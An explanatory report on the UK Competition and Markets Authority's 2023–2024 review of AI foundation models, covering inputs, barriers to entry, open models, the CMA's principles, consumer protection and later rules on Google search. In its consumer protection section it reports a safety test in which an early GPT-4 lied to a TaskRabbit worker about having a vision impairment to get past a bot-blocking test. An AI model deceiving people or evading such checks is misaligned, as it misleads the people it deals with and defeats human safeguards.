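# The UK Competition and Markets Authority's review of AI foundation models, 2023–2024

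## What did the CMA review, and why?

Between May 2023 and April 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition and consumer protection regulator, reviewed the markets for AI foundation models. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. One example is GPT-4, from the US company OpenAI. Microsoft built GPT-4 into its Bing search engine and office software.

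The CMA began with a long and fairly open-minded survey, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), published on 18 September. It described how markets for foundation models might turn out well or badly, and proposed seven principles for companies, on matters such as access to data and chips, choice between models and clear information for consumers. Less than seven months later, Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, said in a press notice, "When we started this work, we were curious. Now, we have real concerns." In its *AI Foundation Models Update paper* (2024), the CMA warned that a small number of technology firms, already powerful in other digital markets, could shape this one in ways that harm competition.

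### Why a competition regulator took this up

The CMA is a non-ministerial government department with a statutory duty to promote competition for the benefit of consumers, and it can act in any sector. It can fine firms for anti-competitive agreements or conduct, review mergers and investigate whole markets. It also enforces the law against unfair commercial practices and unfair contract terms. During the review, it had to take each consumer case to court. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, it can now decide for itself that a firm has broken consumer law, fine the firm and order it to compensate customers. Emma Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, counted 20 investigations under the new regime by October 2026. The CMA's powers apply to AI products as they do to any others, as the CMA (2026) repeated in November 2026, on the day Meta launched its personal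 AI agent, Muse, in the UK.

The immediate reason for the review was the government's March 2023 White Paper on AI regulation. Ministers asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own remits: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. They chose not to introduce new legal duties at first. The CMA supported this approach and presented its review as part of its response. It later wrote seven principles of its own for the economics of foundation models, meant to complement the government's five, which cover every regulator and every use of AI.

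The CMA's interest predated the White Paper. In 2021 it had published a paper on how algorithms can reduce competition and harm consumers. In its AI strategic update, the CMA (2024) traced the work on foundation models to a 2022 horizon scan, an internal exercise to spot technologies that might later cause trouble. In the foreword to the launch document, *AI Foundation Models* (May 2023), Cardell and the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, wrote that the internet and the smartphone had brought a burst of new companies and products, and that such periods can end with market power in few hands. They wanted to look at foundation models while new companies and products were still emerging. Cardell explained in the CMA's *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers* that the aim was to think ahead rather than wait for problems and then correct them.

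Because the CMA reviewed foundation models early, it had less evidence to go on. In its 2023 report, it repeatedly concluded that it was too early to judge questions such as whether customers would find it hard to switch between AI services or whether a firm's existing users would give it a lasting advantage.

### What the review covered and left out

The CMA set out three themes in its launch document: competition among the firms that develop foundation models, the models' effect on competition in other markets such as search and office software, and consumer protection. It said it would leave some other issues to the government or other authorities, which it considered better placed to deal with them. These issues included artificial general intelligence and wider questions of AI alignment (whether AI systems act as their designers and users intend), effects on jobs, online safety, intellectual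 property, and privacy and data protection.

The CMA still covered some of the excluded subjects where they raised consumer law issues. A chatbot that invents facts is partly a safety problem, but it may also mislead buyers, and the CMA gave a whole chapter of the 2023 report to false outputs, fake reviews and fraud. It acknowledged that freely available models may help competition but could also help criminals write more convincing scams, a conflict it could not settle within its remit.

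When it launched the review, the CMA ruled out a detailed assessment of how companies design, make and export advanced chips. By the second phase, however, it was asking companies about the role of AI chips in the supply chain, and it promised a separate paper on the subject.

### The evidence

The CMA launched the review on 4 May 2023 and gave interested parties until 2 June to respond. It had planned a short report for early September but published a 128-page report on 18 September. For this first phase, it gathered information from more than 70 stakeholders, including model developers, businesses that used the models, consumer and industry organisations, and academics. It also read the public research.

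The CMA then began a second phase, partly to test its proposed principles on the people they would affect. According to its *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024), it called publicly for feedback, met over 30 stakeholders, held a workshop with 45 people from civil society and universities, and sent staff to talk to developers and others in the United States. Early in 2024 it went back to about 20 stakeholders to ask what had changed in the market and how consumers were faring. On 11 April 2024 it published the update paper, a 24-page summary with the new warning, and on 16 April it published the technical report, which gave the supporting detail.

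The consultation was wide, but much of the evidence is what interested parties chose to tell a regulator. The CMA said at launch that it did not intend to publish summaries of the submissions, and its 2023 report often attributed claims only to "a third party" or "stakeholders", so outside readers cannot take the source's interests into account. On some points, the CMA had few views to draw on. An important question was whether firms can use data from their users to improve their models, which would help whoever is already ahead. Two stakeholders doubted that the effect mattered much, and another thought it was too soon to tell. With only three opinions to go on, the CMA rightly drew no conclusion.

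### What legal force it had

The CMA did not define a market in this review. In a competition case, it normally has to identify the set of products that compete with one another before it can show that a firm has market power. In a footnote to the 2023 report, the CMA says it uses "markets" only in the plain English sense. It accused no firm of breaking the law, and it presented its examples of harmful conduct as hypothetical. The law firm Cooley, in *UK Antitrust Regulator Outlines Guiding Principles for AI Foundation Model Market* (2023), noted that the CMA had raised no current competition concerns. The CMA's principles were not binding, and it published them as a draft for comment.

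Three formal procedures do have legal consequences, and people sometimes mistake the review for one of them:

- In a market investigation, an independent panel decides whether something about a market harms competition, and the CMA can then impose remedies on the firms in it.
- In a merger review, the CMA asks whether a particular deal would substantially lessen competition, and can block the deal or attach conditions.
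- In an enforcement case, the CMA asks whether a particular firm has broken competition or consumer law, and the firm may face a fine.

In April 2024, the CMA had other investigations running alongside the review, including a market investigation into cloud computing and an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and the review could provide information for them. The CMA warned in the launch document that it might use companies' submissions in its competition and consumer work, or pass them to another regulator. It also gave the review the more modest purpose of helping it decide what to examine more closely.

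### From the data centre to office software

Most of the CMA's worries are about who controls each stage of making an AI product. GPT-4 is a useful example to follow through these stages because it ended up in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook and Microsoft's other office software.

**Chips and cloud.** Ordinary processors are too slow for the enormous number of calculations needed to train a foundation model, so developers use accelerator chips, which do many calculations in parallel. Nvidia was the main supplier of these chips in 2023. A developer can build its own data centre or use a public supercomputer, but most rent chips from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. OpenAI rented from Microsoft, then its exclusive cloud provider. The CMA calls all this computing capacity "compute".

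Developers commonly collect text data from the public web. One widely used collection, C4, holds about 750 gigabytes of cleaned text from web pages copied automatically over twelve years. Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words.

During pre-training, the model learns how tokens relate to one another. The CMA's example is the sentence "I swam across the river to get to the other bank", where "swam" and "river" indicate which kind of bank is meant. Training stores these relations in the model's parameters, which are numbers that the training software adjusts repeatedly. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. The CMA cited an estimate that this training took 34 days on 1,024 Nvidia chips.

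Pre-training gives a model a lot of knowledge but does not teach it to respond appropriately. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of more carefully chosen data. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and the developer uses the ratings to train it to avoid false or harmful ones. A company can also fine-tune a model for a speciality, such as legal drafting.

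A developer can release a model for others to download, or keep it closed and sell access. OpenAI kept GPT-4 closed. Other businesses could send it requests over the internet and pay by the amount of text, either through OpenAI or through Microsoft's cloud-based Azure OpenAI Service.

At the end of the chain, someone builds the model into a product that people use. Copilot, for example, can draft a presentation from a web search and the user's own documents. Each request runs the model again, which uses more compute, so the cloud provider earns money at this stage as well as at the beginning.

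The CMA calls the development and supply of models *upstream*, and the products and services that use them *downstream*. OpenAI is upstream when it sells access to GPT-4. Microsoft is downstream when it sells Copilot, and so is Notion, a smaller company whose text editor includes an AI writing assistant. Chips and cloud computing are the infrastructure for both.

*Vertical integration* means that one firm is active at several of these stages. Google, for example, designs AI chips, runs a cloud business, develops models and puts them into its own office software. In 2023, Microsoft owned its cloud business and office software, but for GPT-4 it relied on a partnership with OpenAI, in which it had reportedly invested over $10 billion. The two companies also competed, since OpenAI offered ChatGPT to some of the people who might use Microsoft's assistants.

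The CMA accepted that integration can make firms more efficient, and that a partnership can give a small developer computing power and money it could not otherwise find. The danger is *foreclosure*, which means shutting rivals out by denying or worsening their access to customers or to something they need. If Notion's assistant depended on a model from a company that also sold office software, that company could refuse to renew the contract, offer Notion a slower version, or raise the price until Notion's product made no money. A firm can also steer customers away from rivals. With *tying*, it supplies one product only together with another, for example by offering an assistant only to businesses that take its whole office suite. With *self-preferencing*, it favours its own product on its own platform, for example by giving its assistant a prominent button and hiding a rival's in a menu.

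A supplier needs both the ability and the incentive to foreclose a rival. It has the ability only if the rival cannot easily go elsewhere, and in 2023 businesses told the CMA that they could switch between model suppliers fairly easily. The CMA's test for incentive compares what the supplier could make by trying to monopolise the downstream market with what it makes by licensing its model. If a supplier makes £10 million a year from licensing to rival writing tools, and cutting them off would add £6 million to the profits of its own office software, it has no reason to foreclose because it would lose £4 million. If the two figures were reversed, it would gain £4 million. The incentive therefore depends on whether more profit comes from licensing models or from selling products that use them, and in 2023 firms were still working out how to charge for AI.

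By April 2024 the CMA thought the largest firms were starting to link their AI services into connected ecosystems in markets where they were already strong. It gave office software as one example. In October 2026, using powers it did not have during the review, the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software (*Proposed decision*, 2026). This status lets the CMA impose rules of conduct on a firm with entrenched power in a digital activity.

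## What did the 2023 report say could keep competitors out?

In its 2023 report, the CMA said that a company needs data, compute, technical expertise and funding to build a foundation model. If a few large firms controlled any of these inputs, they could limit who else built models. The CMA found that some inputs were already scarce, but it did not conclude that large firms were limiting competitors in this way. It also found that entry could become easier or harder depending on how the technology developed.

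### The four inputs

In 2023 a developer could still get most of its training data for free. Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI had pre-trained LLaMA, GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion entirely on freely available sources. The CMA doubted that this would last. It cited research suggesting that developers could run out of high-quality public text within three years, and press reports that Reddit, Twitter and the programmers' site Stack Overflow were raising the price of their data.

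Search companies may have an advantage in collecting and filtering training data. Website owners want to appear in search results, so they are less likely to block a search engine's crawler, the program that copies their pages. A search index also helps its owner tell useful pages from junk. One stakeholder estimated that cleaning ordinary web data to the same standard would cost tens of millions of dollars. Others pointed out that many strong models came from developers with no search index.

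Compute was a more immediate problem, because the right chips were in short supply. A start-up that wanted to train a model in 2023 but had no data centre of its own could rent chips from a cloud provider on demand, but this might be too expensive, and the provider did not guarantee that enough chips would be free. It could reserve capacity, typically for one or three years, which was cheaper and more certain, but it might wait six to nine months for the chips. Or it could seek a partnership, in which the cloud provider offered lower prices and higher priority, and might use the start-up's model in its own services.

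Only a few developers had obtained a partnership. Some developers told the CMA that a partnership was necessary or "critically important", and some suspected that providers favoured larger companies and existing customers. British start-ups also had difficulty because none of the three biggest cloud providers offered Nvidia's A100 chips in the UK, a problem for anyone who could not send personal data abroad.

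In April 2026, the industry was still not buying enough compute to meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), although the largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion that year. The five developers with the most compute probably held under half of the world total between them at the end of 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks spending, chips and progress in AI.

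Expertise was scarce partly because engineers learn to pre-train large models by doing it, and few people outside industry had the computing power to do so. The CMA noted that 65% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2021, up from 41% in 2011, and that large firms could pay the highest salaries or retrain their own software engineers. It received no complaints about non-compete clauses.

Funding looked the least worrying of the four inputs. The French start-up Mistral AI had raised $113 million when it was four weeks old. The CMA was unsure whether such funding would keep smaller firms in the market for long. Open Loop, a policy programme that Meta supports, reported in *Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles* (2025) that the other three inputs were still a challenge for UK organisations in February 2025.

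### Expensive to build, cheap to adapt

The CMA cited estimates that pre-training compute cost about $4 million for the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA and $100 million for Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia. These figures are rough, since elsewhere in the report the CMA gave an estimate of about $10 million for Google's PaLM, which was slightly larger than Megatron-Turing.

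Fine-tuning was far cheaper than pre-training. Researchers had fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA into three capable chatbots, Koala for about $100, Vicuna for about $300 and Alpaca for about $600. Those sums covered only the fine-tuning, because Meta had already paid to pre-train LLaMA. Meta also licensed the original LLaMA for research only, so businesses could not simply sell products built on it. Cheap fine-tuning helps smaller firms compete only as long as others keep releasing good pre-trained models on terms that allow commercial use.

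Using data from Stanford University, the CMA listed 160 foundation models as of August 2023: 68 open, 60 closed and 31 with limited access, such as paid access over the internet. (The three figures add up to 159.) In April 2024, the CMA cited a separate worldwide total of over 330.

The number of models on the 2023 list does not show how much competition there was, because the list included models that Google had already replaced and others that nobody had tried to sell. The CMA found no systematic figures on users or revenue. The best models were also closed. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4, against 68.9 for the largest version of Meta's open Llama 2.

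### Data and model size

The CMA could not tell how these barriers would change, so it set out six uncertainties. In *The UK CMA's AI Foundation Models Initial Report*, published on the legal site Mondaq, the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright objected that the CMA gave no evidence that any of the outcomes it described was likely. That is fair, but the CMA had said in a footnote that the outcomes were stylised and that it did not claim they would happen.

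The first uncertainty was whether developers would need *proprietary data*, meaning data its owner can refuse to share. If public data ran out, and the best private data belonged to firms that already ran search engines, video sites or social networks, those firms could gain a growing lead over other developers. Court rulings against the use of copyrighted web pages would strengthen their position. But the CMA thought that an active market might develop in which data owners sold to all developers on equal terms, or that new training methods might need less data.

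Some of this market had appeared by April 2024. OpenAI had a deal with the publisher Axel Springer, and Google had one with Reddit. Microsoft, Anthropic and Google had all used synthetic data (data generated by software) to train recent models. The CMA had been more doubtful about synthetic data in 2023 because studies had found that models deteriorated when trained on other models' output.

Data has since become a serious expense. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright claim over pirated books. BestHub's *Anthropic Files Confidential IPO Prospectus, Targeting a Trillion‑Dollar Valuation* described this as the largest such settlement in US history. The sum is more than three times what Cohere, one of the better-funded start-ups in the CMA's 2023 table, had raised in total. A new entrant probably could not afford such a settlement, though Anthropic can. Most licence terms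 are confidential, so it is hard to tell whether data owners charge newcomers more than they charge large firms.

The second uncertainty was whether models would keep getting larger. Researchers had found that performance improved fairly predictably with more parameters, data and compute, a pattern known as scaling laws. If a firm could stay competitive only by building ever larger models, the cost would eventually exclude everyone without huge computing resources. The CMA countered that developers also had good reasons to make models smaller, because small models cost less to run. They could store each parameter less precisely, remove parameters that contribute little, or train a small model to imitate a large one.

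Small models have become more capable, while frontier models have become much more expensive to train. By early 2024 Microsoft had Phi-2, a model with only 2.7 billion parameters that Microsoft said beat the largest Llama 2 on some tests. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, had earlier estimated that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with chips and staff as the largest expenses.

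Estimated costs of individual models have grown more slowly. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg used Epoch AI's database to show that the most expensive known training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. Growth of 3.5-fold a year would have multiplied the cost more than sixtyfold by July 2026. The difference may be because developers publish too little about their newest models for anyone to estimate what they cost.

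Companies' total spending, which covers running models as well as training them, is easier to track. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The CMA was right to worry about this barrier.

### General-purpose models and the need for the best

If one model can do almost any task well without customisation, a few models could serve most customers. The CMA thought this might reduce demand for new and different models, and with it the incentive to innovate. Other stakeholders expected models to keep working best after fine-tuning for a particular task, which would leave room for many specialised developers.

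General-purpose models now dominate the rankings, but they still face competition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reproduced a September 2026 ranking in which the top four models were closed and the next four were open. General-purpose models are also not fully general. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six leading models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, as listed in its *Our latest work*.

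If customers needed the best model, they would have to buy from the few firms that could build one. But the CMA pointed out that many tasks are undemanding. A business can sort customer reviews or write product descriptions with a small or open model, and this option limits what the leading developers can charge.

The evidence from 2026 mostly supports the CMA's counter-argument, even for difficult work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged that two open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and other tasks that had brought Anthropic annualised revenue of over $65 billion. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, found that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model and cost 60% as much.

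Customers still pay a lot for the most advanced models. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms, which include makers of some of the best open models, earned only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Revenue understates how much people use open models, because anyone can run one without paying its developer. Fireworks, which runs models for other businesses, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that this was twice the volume OpenAI was handling for business customers at the end of March.

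### Early leaders, large firms and open models

The CMA thought large firms and early entrants could become hard to compete with because they could spread the cost of training over many products, reuse chips and techniques from one model to the next, and collect more feedback from users. An early entrant could also buy inputs before prices rose and make its brand familiar. But early entrants also make expensive mistakes, and their investments can become obsolete. Later entrants can learn from those mistakes, or start from an open model and avoid much of the training cost.

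Anthropic's record shows that a firm could start behind and catch up. In the CMA's 2023 table, Anthropic had raised $1.5 billion, against $11.3 billion for OpenAI. Epoch AI judged in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* that Anthropic was almost certainly still well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025. Yet in November 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue had reached $17 billion in the third quarter.

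A new company would find it difficult to match Anthropic's funding and spending. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports from the company's stock market prospectus that it had raised $141 billion and committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute.

In one paragraph, the 2023 report mentioned "speculative views" that developers could use their models to build better models, a process known as recursive self-improvement. A firm that was slightly ahead could then improve faster than its rivals and extend its lead. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement is now Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. The CMA gave the idea too little space, although it had little evidence in 2023.

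The last of the six uncertainties was whether open models would remain an important part of the market. Their developers might run out of money, impose stricter licences or stop releasing them. A firm could also use an open model to attract partners and customers, then close it once they depended on it. But the CMA also noted that innovation in open models was rapid and that Meta allowed all but the very largest companies to use Llama 2 commercially.

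So far, open models have kept up reasonably well. One way to measure the gap is to ask how long ago the best closed model reached the score that an open model reaches today:

- On 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.
- Mozilla estimated a lag of about four months on long software tasks.
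- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer one in cybersecurity, as the title indicates.

A few months is a short time for a company choosing software, so open models probably restrain prices. These models depend heavily on a few Chinese developers, which have less compute than their American rivals. Epoch AI estimated that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had only 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. Going by Raschka's figures, the gap for everyone else would roughly double if those developers stopped releasing their best models.

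### How power could pass downstream

The CMA cited Boston Consulting Group estimates that creating a new cutting-edge foundation model cost $50–90 million or more, while adapting an existing one for a related task cost $10,000–$100,000. Most businesses that use foundation models will therefore buy access to one rather than build their own. If their supplier also competes with them, it could shut them out of the market by restricting that access.

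The supplier could also be a newer technology firm. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* speculated that Anthropic might buy business software companies, build its Claude models into their products and block other models.

A firm can also use a popular product to win customers for its AI service, either by tying the two together or by making its service the default. The CMA considered the evidence particularly strong that people tend to stay with whatever a device or program offers them first. Switching becomes harder once someone has used an assistant for a while, because it may have learned their writing style and preferences, which a new one would have to learn again. ChatGPT users could already export their conversations in 2023, but it was unclear whether a rival service could use them.

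Feedback from users could help a leading firm extend its lead, more in some markets than in others. If many people ask a search engine similar questions, an answer that satisfies one of them will probably suit the next. Feedback on a very specialised request is less useful for serving other customers. Developers in 2023 reviewed feedback by hand before using it in training, which limited its value. The CMA thought the advantage could grow considerably if firms found a way to incorporate feedback into their models automatically and in real time.

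Plug-ins, which connect a chatbot to another company's service, might produce *network effects*, where a product becomes more attractive as more people use it. For example, when someone asks for a good Italian restaurant nearby, a chatbot can use a plug-in to send the request to a booking service such as OpenTable and include the reply in its answer. A chatbot with more plug-ins attracts more users, and more users attract more plug-ins, until one chatbot may hold a position like an app store's. Its owner could then charge high fees or shut out services that compete with its own. In 2023 companies could easily offer plug-ins for several chatbots at once, which made this less likely.

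The CMA looked at two markets to see how these mechanisms might work. In office software, Google, Microsoft, Adobe and Slack were all adding AI to their existing products. They could show the new features to their existing customers and use data from those products to improve the features. A separate product could not easily match the access that Microsoft's Copilot had to a user's emails and documents. Start-ups such as Notion and Jasper, an AI writing tool for businesses, were trying to compete by offering something different. The CMA warned that separate products could struggle if customers found it hard to leave a connected set of services, but it did not predict who would win.

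The report took the possibility that AI would displace the market leader more seriously in search. ChatGPT had become the fastest-growing app in history even though OpenAI had almost no existing customers, and it answered questions directly, whereas Google had usually given a list of links. Smaller search engines could also buy access to language abilities they could not build themselves. Even an entrant that eventually failed might force an established firm to improve.

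Google was adding AI to its own search engine, and one stakeholder argued that its control of default settings and its large amounts of data gave it advantages that rivals would still be unable to match. Another thought that ChatGPT made so many errors that it might "take a long time" to disrupt Google. AI answers also cost more to produce than ordinary search results. Neeva, a start-up with an AI search engine, had left the market before the CMA published its report.

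## What do the principles ask of companies, and can the CMA enforce them?

The CMA proposed seven principles in September 2023 to keep these markets open and protect consumers, and reduced them to six in April 2024. They are voluntary, so the CMA can penalise a company for ignoring them only if its conduct also breaks competition law, consumer law or a rule made under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. It can also block harmful mergers and impose remedies after a market investigation finds harm to competition, even if no company has broken the law.

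### The seven principles of 2023

The principles apply to developers, which build models, and to deployers, which put models into products. The table paraphrases the summary of the principles in the CMA's press notice and adds a hypothetical example of each.

| Principle | What the CMA wanted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Developers and deployers answer for what their models tell consumers. | A shop breaches it by refusing a refund that its chatbot promised and blaming the model's developer. |
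| Access | Companies can keep obtaining key inputs without unnecessary restrictions. | A cloud provider breaches it by cancelling a start-up's chip reservation because the start-up has built a rival model. |
| Diversity | The market keeps a range of business models, both open and closed. | A developer honours it by releasing one model for download while selling access to another. |
| Choice | Businesses have enough options for using models. | A cloud provider honours it by offering competitors' models alongside its own. |
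| Flexibility | Customers can switch models or use several. | A developer breaches it with a contract that forbids customers to use any other model. |
| Fair dealing | Firms avoid anti-competitive self-preferencing, tying and bundling. | A dominant software firm breaches it by selling its office suite only to customers who also buy its AI assistant. |
| Transparency | Businesses and consumers learn about the risks and limits of generated content. | A bank honours it by telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot that can make mistakes. |

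Diversity describes a whole market, so a company cannot check its own compliance with that principle as it can check whether it deals fairly or tells customers about its chatbot. A developer that keeps its only model closed does not harm diversity if enough others release open ones.

### What changed in 2024

The final principles are access, diversity, choice, fair dealing, transparency and accountability. The CMA merged flexibility into choice because it thought both had the same aim. Customers lost little, since the choice principle still covers switching services, using several and moving data between them.

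The CMA also changed how the principles related to each other. In Cooley's description of the 2023 principles, accountability was the overarching principle, access and diversity concerned model development, and transparency concerned consumers. Some stakeholders then asked the CMA to clarify which principles applied at which stage of the supply chain. The CMA said that all six applied at every stage.

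The CMA gave more detail on accountability, using three cases. A company that builds and deploys its own model controls the whole process. One that buys access to a model controls its own fine-tuning but depends on the developer for information about pre-training. The developer of an open model has little control after release, so whoever modifies the model must understand the effects of their changes.

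Four of the six final principles mention partnerships and integrated firms, which had become a larger concern for the CMA. In response to feedback, the CMA made its wording on transparency more specific, saying that developers should inform deployers and deployers should inform users. Some stakeholders argued that companies don't always need to disclose that a service uses AI, because it may be obvious and repeated notices are clumsy. The CMA still asked deployers to make it clear when a service uses a foundation model, but did not ask for a notice at every step.

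Others doubted that models built in different ways could work together, or interoperate. The CMA accepted that this might be difficult but kept interoperability between services in the choice principle. It also heard that people who deliberately misuse AI should be held accountable. It agreed that they may be, but said developers and deployers should take possible misuse into account when they design their systems.

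The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, had argued that regulators should make some forms of transparency compulsory. The CMA only urged companies to adopt good practices, such as testing models for weaknesses and letting users report bad answers.

Stakeholders strongly supported the use of principles, and none asked for changes to the fair dealing principle. This support is weak evidence that companies would behave differently, because a company risks almost nothing by endorsing a voluntary rule against conduct that competition law may already forbid.

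The evidence on switching was also limited, because most of the stakeholders the CMA asked had never switched model suppliers. They pointed to one obstacle that the 2023 principles had not mentioned. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had promised to cover customers' costs if someone sued them over copyright in a model's output. Not every developer could afford to make that promise, so a cautious business might stay with a large supplier even if a smaller one had a better model.

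### Why consumers need protection

The CMA based its transparency and accountability principles on four problems from its 2023 report: false outputs, manipulation, undisclosed use of AI and unclear routes to redress.

Researchers found that GPT-4 made basic mistakes. When they asked it to summarise medical notes, it added a body mass index that the notes did not contain. It also gave the wrong gate for a McDonald's at Seattle's airport. A reader can catch the first error by checking the notes, but would need another source to catch the second. In one test, ChatGPT made up unverifiable information in response to an estimated 11.4% of queries.

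Developers have since replaced those models, so the error rates are out of date. The CMA's point about trust is less dated. It cited a warning from OpenAI that more truthful models can be more dangerous, because people stop checking them. In a Deloitte survey, 43% of UK users of generative AI wrongly believed that its answers were always factually correct, compared with 19% of all respondents. The survey could not show whether using AI made people trust it or whether people who already trusted it were more likely to use it.

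The evidence on manipulation was more tentative. In an online experiment with 1,500 participants, people who wrote with an AI assistant that promoted a particular view were more likely to agree with that view afterwards. In a safety test, an early version of GPT-4, with fewer safeguards than the final one, falsely told a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment, to get help with a test designed to block bots. Advertising is a more ordinary risk. Microsoft was exploring adverts in Bing's chat answers. Hidden advertising is already illegal, and consumers cannot judge a recommendation properly if they do not know that a company paid for it.

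People are also poor at recognising generated content. In an OpenAI study, readers could tell GPT-3's articles from human ones only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. The CMA thought labels would help but not be enough. Someone can copy text without its label, and researchers have found ways to remove watermarks, which are signals embedded in generated content. By 2024, companies scored an average of 85% on a Stanford index for how clearly their interfaces told users about AI. Yet only 17% of UK adults said they could often recognise when they were using AI, perhaps because much of it is built into unlabelled products.

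If a chatbot's answer costs someone money, the developer, the company that fine-tuned the model and the shop that used it may all blame one another. The CMA calls this the "many hands" problem. In its update paper, it was concerned that businesses were already denying responsibility for AI tools on their own websites. It cited a case from February 2024 in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him.

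That ruling does not bind British courts, but UK law leads to a similar result in many cases. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, digital content that a business sells must be of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described. This duty applies whether or not the business built the model itself, and the business cannot exclude it through its terms and conditions.

The law on unfair commercial practices also covers free services. It can sometimes apply to a company that never deals with consumers directly. The CMA cited a case in which a court held an energy company liable because it had helped write a misleading sales script for its subsidiary's staff. A model developer could face a similar argument if its connection with a misleading sale were direct enough.

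### Are the principles too vague to matter?

Stakeholders complained that words such as "open", "closed" and "interoperability" meant different things in different contexts. The principles also rely on terms such as "undue" and "sufficient". The CMA did not say, for example, how long a start-up must wait for chips before a restriction on access becomes undue, so companies could not be sure that they complied. Customers could not sue a company for failing to follow the principles.

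The CMA said that companies already had legal obligations and that it would intervene where necessary. This is convincing for accountability and transparency, because consumer law covers much of the same conduct. It is also convincing for fair dealing, at least when a dominant firm is involved.

In 2023, the CMA had the least legal power to enforce access, diversity and choice, the principles that most directly addressed its fear of concentration. A company without market power can usually refuse to supply a competitor. If a company is dominant, the CMA has to define the market and prove an abuse, which can take years. A market investigation does not require proof of abuse, but it can also be slow. No law requires a market to contain both open and closed models.

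### What the 2024 Act added

The Act lets the CMA write binding rules for a few very large firms. It can give a firm *strategic market status* if the firm has substantial and entrenched market power, and a position of strategic significance, in a digital activity linked to the UK. The firm must also have turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in a single quarter, so the turnover test probably won't exclude the leading AI developers for long, but the CMA would still have to show that their market power was entrenched.

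Designation allows the CMA to impose *conduct requirements*, which are rules written for the designated firm and activity. It does not mean that the firm has done anything wrong, as Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action* points out. Each requirement must be proportionate and serve at least one of three purposes: fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. These are close to three of the CMA's AI principles, and the CMA said in 2023 that the principles would inform its use of the new powers. The CMA can fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking a requirement.

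Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to enforce consumer law directly, also with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Unlike conduct requirements, consumer law applies to every business, so even a small retailer could be fined if its chatbot misleads customers. In April 2024, the CMA said it was considering guidance on chatbots and on AI built into other software.

### Google's search engine and AI

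The CMA has used its digital markets powers on AI most clearly in search. It opened an investigation on 14 January 2025 and designated Google on 10 October, according to the CMA's *Google's general search and search advertising services*. The designation covers AI Overviews, the generated summaries above ordinary results, and AI Mode, which answers searches in a conversation. The CMA left out Google's separate assistant, Gemini, but said it would keep this under review.

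In January 2026, the CMA proposed four conduct requirements. According to PPC Land's *Britain's watchdog aims for Google's AI*, they covered publishers' control over the use of their content in AI, fair ranking, choice screens on Android and Chrome, and data portability.

The publisher requirement deals with Google's use of websites' pages in AI summaries. A news site that wants readers from Google must let Google copy its pages. Google can then use those pages to write an AI Overview, and a reader satisfied with the summary may never visit the site. The publisher could not keep its work out of the summaries without making its ordinary search results less useful.

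The CMA imposed the requirement on 3 June 2026. Under the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must:

- give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI
- explain clearly how it uses that content
- give publishers detailed figures on how users engage with their content in AI search features
- take reasonable steps to attribute content accurately and give users a clear way to reach it
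- explain its approach to attribution.

The CMA's *Publisher CR final decision* applies the rule beyond search results, to Google's use of search content in its broader generative AI services. Publishers can stop Google from using their material to train or fine-tune its models, according to the British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction*.

This could affect competition between developers as well as publishers' income. OpenAI had to negotiate with Axel Springer for its content, while Google could use content from publishers that could not realistically leave its search engine. The requirement reduces that advantage, but none of the five duties requires Google to pay for content. An opt-out also helps publishers less if Google has already used their articles in training, because developers cannot easily remove text from a trained model.

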